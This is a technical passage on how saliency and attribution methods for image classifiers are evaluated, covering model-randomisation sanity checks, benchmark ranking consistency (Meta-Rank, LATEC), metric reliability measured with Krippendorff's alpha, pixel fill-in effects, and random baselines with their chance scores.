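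Methods that multiply by the gradient pass DiFull almost by construction, and a map spread evenly over the right cell would also get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a coarse check that a faithful method must pass, but that doesn't prove faithfulness. The DiFull results are still strong evidence against Grad-CAM when an object's position matters.

#### Blur and propagation rules

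Smoothing can change a ranking as much as the choice of layer can. Suppose the right cell has two pixels with scores of +5 and −3, and a wrong cell has two with +3 and −5. The Grid Pointing Game counts only positive scores, so the result is 5/8, or 0.63. Averaging within each cell gives both pixels in the right cell a score of +1 and both in the wrong cell −1, which raises the result to a perfect 1.0.

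The conference version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, shows the same effect on VGG11. Integrated Gradients at the input, smoothed with a kernel 257 pixels wide, scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

Whether smoothing helps depends on the backbone. It improved Input×Gradient on VGG11 but brought no systematic gain on ResNet18. The likely reason is that ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When Rao and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG11, the benefit disappeared. Smoothed Input×Gradient would therefore look far better in a benchmark that used only plain VGG11 than in one that used ResNet18.

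The results of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can depend heavily on its settings. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs according to a rule. One rule has a parameter γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localised poorly when γ was 0.01 or below, particularly at the input, but did well at every layer when γ was larger. They suggest that a large γ preserves the signs from the last layer on the way back, so the result depends largely on how well LRP localises at that layer. LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and can give high scores to pixels with no influence on the output.

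### Does the map depend on the trained weights?

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the model-randomisation test to check this. The experimenter computes a map, replaces trained weights with random ones, computes the map again and measures how similar the two are. The cascading version randomises the layers progressively from the output down to the input, while another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. If the map hardly changes, the method is useless for debugging the network.

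In a companion data-randomisation test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, trains a second network on the shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed the model-randomisation test because its maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, the unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

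Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps ranked pixels similarly before and after the classifier's layers were randomised, provided the comparison used absolute values. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

A linear model with weights of +1 or −1 shows why. For an image with pixel values 9, 5 and 1, Input×Gradient gives scores of ±9, ±5 and ±1. Taking absolute values gives every such model the same map (9, 5, 1), so the rank correlation between any two models' maps is 1. If the signs are kept, the correlation between one model's map and those of all eight possible models averages zero. The absolute values mostly reflect the image because they omit the signs, which contain what the model has learned.

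#### Objections to the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues review earlier criticisms of these checks. Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the experimenter keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld found that some failures come from the choice of task, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently on another model and task.

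Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP do poorly on model randomisation. But both clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients on three networks when image regions were covered with blurred patches in the order each map ranked them.

One explanation is noise. A common measure of similarity between maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares the maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

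(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two independent noise patterns have zero expected covariance, so this factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success on the test may have nothing to do with the weights.

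The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, changing the upper layers cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should assign the grass no importance before or after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

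Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. If one group of neurons has activations at least five times as strong as those of another group of equal size, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger group.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods by how much their maps change. Their argument about noise is convincing whichever methods one prefers. The evidence from blurred patches is less decisive because, as they acknowledge, the blurred images also differ from anything the network saw in training. Five of the six authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, one of the methods that benefits from their argument.

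#### A random model is not a random map

A random model is a network with random weights, but an attribution method applied to it and a real image can still produce a map that looks sensible. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16 and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and a golfer's ball and flagstick, but not the lake or the grass.

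A random map is generated without the network. If the experimenter draws fresh noise each time, the maps from before and after the weights are randomised are unrelated, so the random map passes the model-randomisation test. If the experimenter reuses the same noise, the two maps are identical and the random map fails. A map that changes with the weights may therefore still be no better than noise, while a map that beats noise on some metric may do so because of the image or the architecture rather than the trained weights. A benchmark needs to compare each saliency map both with random maps and with maps from a network whose weights have been randomised.

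#### Repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They also recommended randomising the network either from the input upwards or all at once, and dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score, which keeps zero scores at zero.

The Smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. If noise had improved the gradient methods' scores, this averaging should make their maps more alike before and after randomisation. It did, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise left after averaging could account for some of the remaining gap, but most of it probably has another cause.

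The Efficient version does not compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the weights are random:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained.

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. It is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. Suppose a trained network's map has 70% of its scores in one bin and 10% in each of three others, and the random network's map has 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.28, which gives a metric score of 0.36.

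Hedström and colleagues scored a random map alongside ten attribution methods. It ranked lower on the Efficient version of the test than on the original, as a random map should. Noise has about the same entropy whatever the network, so its score is close to zero. But in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one variant of LRP ranked slightly lower still. Their maps can become simpler when the weights are random, which makes the score negative but doesn't show that the methods ignore the weights.

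Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on the Efficient version, the reverse of the original result. All ten methods changed to some degree, so they all pass if the test is scored only as pass or fail. The test is therefore useful for ruling out a broken method but poor for choosing among the rest.

### How far a ranking carries over

Two benchmarks from 2024 varied the settings on a large scale and reached different conclusions. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) introduced Meta-Rank, which compares eight methods in 26 test cases. Each case combines one of six convolutional networks, one of four datasets and one of two removal orders. One order removes the most important pixels first, as in deletion. The other removes the least important first, so accuracy should stay high for as long as possible if the map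 is good.

Duan and colleagues ranked the methods in each case and computed the rank correlation between cases that differed in one respect. They called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What differed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

By contrast, the rankings hardly changed between epochs 100 and 200 of the same training run. That does not show how much they would change if someone retrained the network from a different random initialization.

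The threshold of 0.8 makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. With eight methods, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a value of 0.7 is evidence of agreement. Two methods with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance. Even so, a ranking from one network and dataset is clearly a weak guide to the ranking from another.

Meta-Rank pools the cases. For each pair of methods, it converts the share P of cases that one method wins into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases gets log(20/6), or 1.20. Meta-Rank then gives each method a score so that the difference between two methods' scores matches the log-odds for that pair. With 28 pairs and only eight scores, the match is usually only approximate. A method that wins every case against another would have infinite log-odds.

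Input×Gradient scored highest (2.32), followed by Integrated Gradients (2.07) and DeepLIFT (1.08), which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The other five methods had negative scores. The eight published scores add up to zero, so a positive score means that a method did better than the average competitor, not better than chance. Even if all eight methods were worse than a random map, some would still have positive scores.

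Klein, Lüth and colleagues built the other benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and three kinds of input (images, 3D volumes and point clouds). For each kind of input, they used three datasets and three network architectures, one of them a transformer.

The metrics often disagreed, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. Among the 11 metrics of faithfulness (how well a map matches the model's behaviour), Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion for images but 13th on two other metrics. LRP Attention, a method for transformers, ranked first on three metrics and last on another. The standard deviation of LRP Attention's ranks was 6.0, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17.

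Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would, at a significance level of 0.1. On images, the faithfulness metrics did so in 44% of cases on average, but in every case for Expected Gradients (another name for GradientSHAP) and in none for occlusion.

To limit the influence of any one metric, LATEC first combines the scores from different datasets and networks, then ranks the methods separately on each metric. It reports the average of these ranks and their spread. On faithfulness for images, DeepLIFT SHAP had the best average rank, 4.8, and Expected Gradients was next at 5.9. If all the ranks were random and independent, an average over 11 metrics would be 9, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Expected Gradients is therefore about two standard deviations better than a random ranking, while Integrated Gradients, at 7.5,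 is only about one standard deviation better. Several of the metrics are closely related, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests. The ranks also compare the methods only with each other, because Klein and colleagues deliberately left out synthetic baselines.

Unlike Duan and colleagues, Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose rankings changed with the architecture. Rankings depended more on the kind of input. LIME had the worst average rank on faithfulness for images (14.7 out of 17) and the best for point clouds (5.2 out of 14).

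Differences in study design help reconcile the two findings. Duan and colleagues compared single cases, where chance has more influence, while LATEC takes medians over many images and combines cases. LATEC also includes methods that do consistently badly on images, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which makes any two rankings look more alike. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, method rankings on the Pointing Game correlate at only 0.35 on average across eight backbones, which is closer to Meta-Rank's result.

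Meta-Rank and LATEC both place LRP behind the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients on faithfulness for images, whereas Binder and colleagues found several LRP variants ahead of all three. The studies used different propagation rules, networks and ways of removing pixels, and nobody can tell which of these reversed the order until they are changed one at a time.

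## Checking that the metric gives repeatable answers

Two benchmarks can rank the same methods differently because the metric gives inconsistent scores. If much of a score depends on something other than the map, a good method may look no better than a random map, and a mediocre one may come first by luck. Suppose a benchmark compares the average scores of ten equally good methods on a noisy metric. The highest average will typically be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value by chance alone.

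*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested whether metrics are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results. The best check would be to score maps already known to be correct, but ordinary classifiers do not come with such maps. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable metric can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

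### Reliability measures from psychological testing

In psychological testing, several raters may give the same person a battery of tests, and psychologists then measure how well the raters agree. In Tomsett and colleagues' analogy, the classifier is the person, each attribution method is a test, and each image is a rater. They measured:

- inter-rater reliability, which is high if different images put the methods in the same order
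- inter-method reliability, which is high if the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image
- internal consistency, which is high if different metrics agree about the maps of one method.

They left out test-retest reliability, the agreement between two runs of the same test, because their methods and classifier were deterministic. But a metric that fills removed pixels with random colours can give the same image a different score on each run. Running it twice on the same images would show how much of its variation comes from the fill-in.

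Other researchers use these terms differently. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) uses "inter-method reliability" for agreement between metrics, which Tomsett and colleagues call internal consistency. Metric names are also inconsistent. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) cites a review of nearly a hundred metrics in which several papers used the same name for different calculations.

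#### Krippendorff's alpha

Tomsett and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose a metric ranks three methods on four images:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
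| Image 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

To get D_o, take every pair of images and square the difference between the ranks they give to the same method. There are 6 pairs of images and 3 methods, so 18 squared differences. They add up to 3 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, so D_o = 14/18, or 0.78. For D_e, put all 12 ranks in one pool and compare every rank with every other, whichever methods they belong to. The 66 squared differences add up to 96, so D_e = 96/66, or 1.45. Then

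α = 1 − (14/18) / (96/66) = 0.47.

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same order. A value near 0 means the orders agree no better than chance, and a negative value means they disagree systematically. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. In the example, two images give the order A, B, C and the other two each swap one neighbouring pair. Four images would agree at least this well one time in eight even if every order were equally likely on every image.

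### How consistent are the rankings?

Tomsett and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They computed maps for all 10,000 test images with the gradient, Input×Gradient, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores. They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

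Two of their metrics measure the average drop in the network's output as pixels are removed one by one, up to 100 of the 1,024. One removes the most relevant pixels first and is essentially the original output minus the deletion score. The other removes the least relevant pixels first, as in half of Meta-Rank's test cases. The third metric, faithfulness, removes each pixel on its own and correlates the pixels' attributions with the drops they cause. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

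| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

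Every alpha is far below 0.65. Removing more pixels made the rankings more consistent. Including the edge detector also raised alpha on faithfulness and on most-relevant-first removal, because the edge detector ranked low on most images. A reliably bad map raises alpha without making the metric better at distinguishing real methods, so alpha should be computed without such maps.

The best-scoring method depended on the colours used to fill in the removed pixels. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, Input×Gradient had the best average score with the average colour, and DeepSHAP had the best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, DeepSHAP third and Input×Gradient last.

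Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for this reversal. First, the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting those in the average colour removes little information. Second, Input×Gradient and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so removal from the lowest score up starts with these pixels. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its output. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods did better than a random order.

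#### Single images and averages

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to how good the methods' maps will be on future images. This is true of any single image, but the average over many images can be repeatable even if alpha is low. A standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of an average over k raters:

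reliability of the average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

With an alpha of 0.13, the average over 100 images has a reliability of 0.94. Even with an alpha of 0.04, it is 0.81 for 100 images and 0.98 for 1,000. Tomsett and colleagues' confidence intervals for the averages were very narrow. A benchmark with 1,000 images can therefore produce a ranking that would hold for another 1,000 images, as long as the network, fill-in and order of removal stay the same. Using more images does not prevent the reversals described above, because those come from changing the metric.

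Alpha can also be low for reasons that have nothing to do with the metric. If all the methods are equally good, or if each is best on a different kind of image, even a perfect metric will rank them inconsistently.

#### Do different metrics agree?

For maps from a single method, Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 between two metrics, faithfulness and most-relevant-first removal. Gevaert and colleagues tested more metrics and confirmed that they seem to measure different things.

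Vandersmissen and Oramas tested six methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and got more encouraging results for versions of the same metric. On ResNet-50, different versions of insertion correlated at 0.76 to 0.94, and different versions of deletion at 0.85 to 0.96. The versions differed in the fill-in and in whether they replaced single pixels or 9-by-9 blocks. But the correlation between insertion and deletion was −0.62 to −0.84, with one scale reversed so that higher was better on both. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the two metrics define a good map in opposite ways.

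At least part of this has a simpler explanation. On some images, the model's output stays high whichever saliency map is used, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. This probably also inflates the correlations between versions of one metric, making them weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. Subtracting a random map's score on the same image would remove much of this effect.

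The deletion and insertion scores also rank the methods differently when averaged over all images, and differences between images cannot explain that. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the six methods (0.062) but one of the worst insertion scores (0.237). RISE had the best insertion score (0.499) but the second-worst deletion score (0.132). Vandersmissen and Oramas suspected sparsity was the cause, because gradient maps put high scores on scattered pixels while RISE produces broad blobs. When they blurred the Integrated Gradients maps, the insertion score improved to 0.377 and the deletion score worsened to 0.131.

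Sarpong and Commey recommend evaluating a method on several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

### Inputs the classifier never saw in training

Removing pixels produces images unlike any the classifier saw in training (out-of-distribution images). The classifier's output may then drop because the image has lost information, or only because it differs from the training images. *Back to the Baseline* credits this argument to Hooker and colleagues.

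*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) gives examples in which removing random pixels changed the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer, even though most of the content was still visible. This happened whether the pixels were deleted, blurred or set to the average colour.

Painting over a whole edge with the average colour leaves an outline behind, because it changes the edge's contrast but not its position. Random colours destroy the outline but add noise. Blurring keeps the broad shapes and colours, so it removes less information than the other two.

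Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, measured how much the choice of fill-in changes rankings. They scored methods with black, white, random and uniform fill-ins, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For pixel flipping, another name for deletion, τ between two fill-ins was sometimes below 0.2. A τ of 0.2 means that two rankings agree on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For selectivity, which removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels instead of scattered pixels, τ was always above 0.85. This suggests that removing patches makes a benchmark less sensitive to the fill-in.

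*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins. This is better than relying on one fill-in, but an average can hide a reversal between them, so a benchmark should also report the scores for each. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds two more settings to vary: the size of the removed regions and whether the metric tracks the predicted class or the true one.

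Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR, removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, retrains the network and measures how far its accuracy falls. The network has then been trained on altered images, but it may rely on features that the original did not use, so the result does not strictly describe the original. Tomsett and colleagues did not test ROAR because it needs a lot of computing and cannot score an individual map.

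### Random maps as a test of the metric

A random map can test the metric as well as the saliency methods. A metric that ranks noise above methods that work is faulty. Stassin and colleagues compared 14 metrics on nine methods and three "dummy" maps: random noise, the output of an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

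None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies low. Pixel flipping and selectivity ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. One metric, which checks whether the output rises steadily as increasingly important pixels are restored, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other. On VGG-16, all the methods had very similar average ranks, as one would expect if their order changed from image to image.

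Selectivity's rankings barely depended on the fill-in, so its result shows that a metric can be stable under one change of settings and still give noise a good rank.

The dummy methods also revealed a flaw in a stability metric, the local Lipschitz estimate. It is meant to favor maps that change little when the image changes slightly, but it rated the edge detector, which reacts to small changes, among the best methods. Max-Sensitivity correctly ranked the central blob first, since the blob never changes.

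Noise is a clearer test of a faithfulness metric than a central blob or an edge detector. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central blob can cover relevant pixels without using the network, and an edge detector can trace the object. If either ranks well, the reason may be how the photographs were composed rather than a fault in the metric.

#### Measuring the distance from random

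Cohen and colleagues compared the real methods with noise by rescaling each metric's scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, then measuring the distance between the real methods' average and the random map's score.

| How the metric alters pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurs them | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sets them to the average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
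| Repaints them with an image generator | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The average colour hardly separated real methods from noise on VGG and AlexNet. On a vision transformer, however, it reached 0.54.

The last row is Cohen and colleagues' own metric, Stratified Inpainting. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the highest-ranked patches as the classifier's second choice of class. The map scores only if the classifier then switches to that class. Removing a cat's head might make a classifier answer "jigsaw puzzle", and the older metrics would count that as a success.

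This is a sensible way to reduce the damage to the image, but the distances overstate how much better the new metric is. Because of the rescaling, methods scoring 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 against noise at 0.49 get the same distance as methods scoring 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 against noise at 0.4. The distance also has no sign, so it would be just as large if the real methods did worse than noise.

Stratified Inpainting also puts random maps at a disadvantage. It weights each success by how much of the method's new map falls on the repainted patches or on patches the method had already highlighted for the second class. If the random map is redrawn each time and the generator repaints 10% of the image, this overlap is only about 19% (1 − 0.9²). A random map therefore loses most of its score even when the classifier switches.

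The top-ranked method also depended on the metric here. On all the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first under the older metrics, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, did best under Stratified Inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefits under the older metrics because its maps are scattered, and removing scattered pixels damages the image. That is plausible, but their own metric repaints patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which suits coarse maps like Grad-CAM's.

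In the user study, 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the maps that Stratified Inpainting ranked highest. This shows that the maps look convincing, but they could still be wrong. For example, if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, most people would probably still prefer a map that highlights the wolf.

### Thresholds in localisation scores

Metrics that compare a map with an object's outline have settings of their own. A common metric of this kind is intersection over union (IoU). To compute it, the experimenter rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold, and divides the area where they overlap the outlined object by the total area the two cover together. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* tested how much the threshold matters, using seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. The table shows five of the methods.

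| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | All thresholds (AUC-IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME moves from fourth place at a threshold of 0.3 to second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score never changes. Its maps presumably contained only two values, so every threshold kept the same pixels. The other methods lost pixels as the threshold rose.

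Integrated Gradients came last at all three thresholds. Its AUC-IoU was 33% lower than its score at the 0.3 threshold and 203% higher than its score at the 0.7 threshold. This difference is the basis for the claim in the study's abstract that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, but it is not a change in rank.

AUC-IoU, the study's proposed replacement, is the area under the curve of IoU as the threshold goes from 0.05 to 0.95. This range is 0.9 wide, so a map whose IoU is the same at every threshold scores 90% of that IoU. This is why LIME drops from 0.157 to 0.141.

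Although the study calls this threshold-free, the result depends on how a map's values are spaced. For example, if every score is squared, a pixel at 0.7 falls to 0.49 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.5. Keeping the same share of pixels from every map, such as the top 10%, would avoid this problem.

The study also doesn't compare its results with a random map. For its large lesions, which cover at least 14% of the image, a map of uniform random values would have an AUC-IoU of at least 0.105, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.087. Integrated Gradients may still put its highest values in the right places. A map with few high values keeps few pixels at most thresholds, which lowers its IoU even if those pixels are inside the lesion. Shuffling the pixels of each map would give a fairer random baseline, since it preserves the distribution of values.

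### When no method beats a random map

If no method in a benchmark beats a random map, the methods may be bad, the metric may be unable to detect good maps, or there may be too few images. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these is true.

In the four-pixel model used earlier to explain deletion, the right order scored 0.20 and a random order 0.40 on average. Suppose instead that the classifier is so fragile that removing any single pixel drops its output to 0.1. All 24 orders then have a deletion score of 0.10, so a perfect map scores the same as a random one.

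To find out which case applies, an experimenter needs a map that is known to be good. One way to get such a map is to build in the ground truth, as in DiFull, so that only certain pixels can affect the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends this approach to tables and time series. The experimenter then scores the true map alongside the real methods and the random map.

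| Does the true map beat random? | Do the methods beat random? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The metric can detect good maps, and the methods found something |
| Yes | No | The methods failed |
| No | No | The metric is blind here, or there are too few images |
| No | Yes | The metric rewards something else, such as compact maps |

A metric that works on the planted task may still fail on ordinary photographs. To check it there, the experimenter can search for the map with the best possible score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for insertion and deletion. If even an optimised map cannot beat a random one, the metric cannot rank any method above random on those images.

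If the optimised map does much better than random, the metric can at least distinguish between maps, but a correct map may still score poorly. The search may have found pixels that happen to push the altered image towards the right class. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines this possibility by optimising the insertion curve and then looking at the network's hidden layers. Insertion and deletion measure only the output, so they cannot show whether the network reaches it through the same internal computation as for the original image.

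Deliberately bad maps are also useful for testing a metric. Average Drop, another common metric, multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the classifier's output falls, where a smaller fall is better. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it always gets a perfect score. This result is repeatable but gives no information about the classifier. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

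Even a metric that passes these checks may not identify the methods that help people most. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and μFidelity (a correlation-based metric) were poor predictors of how useful the methods were in practice.

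## Random and other trivial baselines, and which methods beat them

Whether a saliency method beats a random baseline can depend on which random map is used. The usual choice is independent noise in every pixel, but real saliency maps differ from it in ways unrelated to the classifier. Most are smoother, many have higher values near the middle of the picture, and some follow edges. Other trivial baselines share one or more of these properties, so experimenters can use them to check whether such a property explains a method's score.

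| Baseline | What it controls for | Too easy to beat when | Too hard to beat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixel noise | The share of the image that the object covers | The metric rewards smooth maps | Scattered removal breaks the classifier |
| Noise as smooth as the real maps | The grain of the map | Objects sit in the middle of the picture | The metric rewards blur and the noise is blurrier than the maps |
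| The method's map for another image | Grain, spread of scores and usual position | The other image has an unusual layout | The relevant pixels are in the same place in every image |
| Central blob | Photographers' habit of centring the subject | Objects are small and off-centre | Objects are large |
| Edge detector | Contrast within the image | The background is full of edges | Only the object has sharp edges |
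| Blank map | What the metric awards to a map without content | The metric needs high scores in the right place | The metric rewards stability or low scores |

Smoothed noise should be as coarse as the maps from the method being tested. For Grad-CAM, one can shuffle the 49 cells of its 7 by 7 grid before enlarging it, which moves the scores to random places but keeps their values and coarseness. Coarseness matters even on metrics where smoothing doesn't change the average chance score. Suppose an object covers 18% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Pixel noise and coarse noise both put an average of 18% of their total on the object. But with uniform random numbers, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.001 for pixel noise and 0.03 for 49 independent cells. On a single image, a score of 0.21 would therefore be about 30 standard deviations above the average for pixel noise, but only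 about one for coarse noise.

The same method's map for a different image is a stricter check, because it shares the method's typical texture and spatial biases. It is not a random baseline in the narrow sense, since it depends on the classifier. It shows how much of its score the method would get without using the image being explained.

The central blob can be a strong baseline on the Pointing Game. A single bright point in the middle of the image scores a hit whenever the box around the object contains the centre, and any box that spans more than half the image's width and more than half its height must contain it. Nishankar and colleagues' boxes cover 59% of the image on average. If every box had that size and the image's proportions, the bright point would score 1.0, above Grad-CAM's 0.93. A box of the same shape that covers 10% of the image, placed uniformly at random within it, would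 contain the centre 21% of the time.

### Scattered pixels and compact regions

Random deletion can do more damage than removing one compact region of the same size because it changes more of the windows that a network's first layer processes. In ResNet-50, these windows are 7 by 7 pixels. If someone removes 10% of the pixels at random, a window stays intact only if all 49 of its pixels do, which has a probability of 0.9⁴⁹, or 0.6%. A square that covers 10% of the image touches only about one window in eight.

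Pixel noise is hard to beat on deletion for methods with compact maps, but easy to beat on insertion, where a compact map restores a recognisable piece of the object and noise restores only scattered pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage that scattered changes do by themselves, by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

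Retraining also reverses the comparison between scattered pixels and compact regions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed either random pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset and retrained the network each time.

| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
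| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Pixel noise is a weak baseline for metrics that retrain the network after removing pixels, because the network can learn to fill in a single missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot reconstruct a whole head hidden under a rectangle. A method with compact maps can therefore beat this baseline without finding any important features.

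### Deriving the chance score

For several metrics, the chance score follows from the size of the object. In a map of independent noise, every pixel is equally likely to have the highest saliency, so the chance score on the Pointing Game is the fraction of the image inside the object's bounding box.

On the energy-based Pointing Game, if the noise has no negative values, each of the N pixels has the same expected share of the total attribution, which is 1/N because the shares add up to 1. An object that covers a fraction a of the image contains aN pixels, so its expected share is aN × 1/N = a.

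For intersection over union (IoU), suppose someone selects as many pixels as the object has, aN, at random. A share a of the selected pixels will fall on the object on average, so the overlap is a × aN = a²N. The selection and the object together cover aN + aN − a²N pixels. The chance score is therefore about

a²N / (2aN − a²N) = a / (2 − a).

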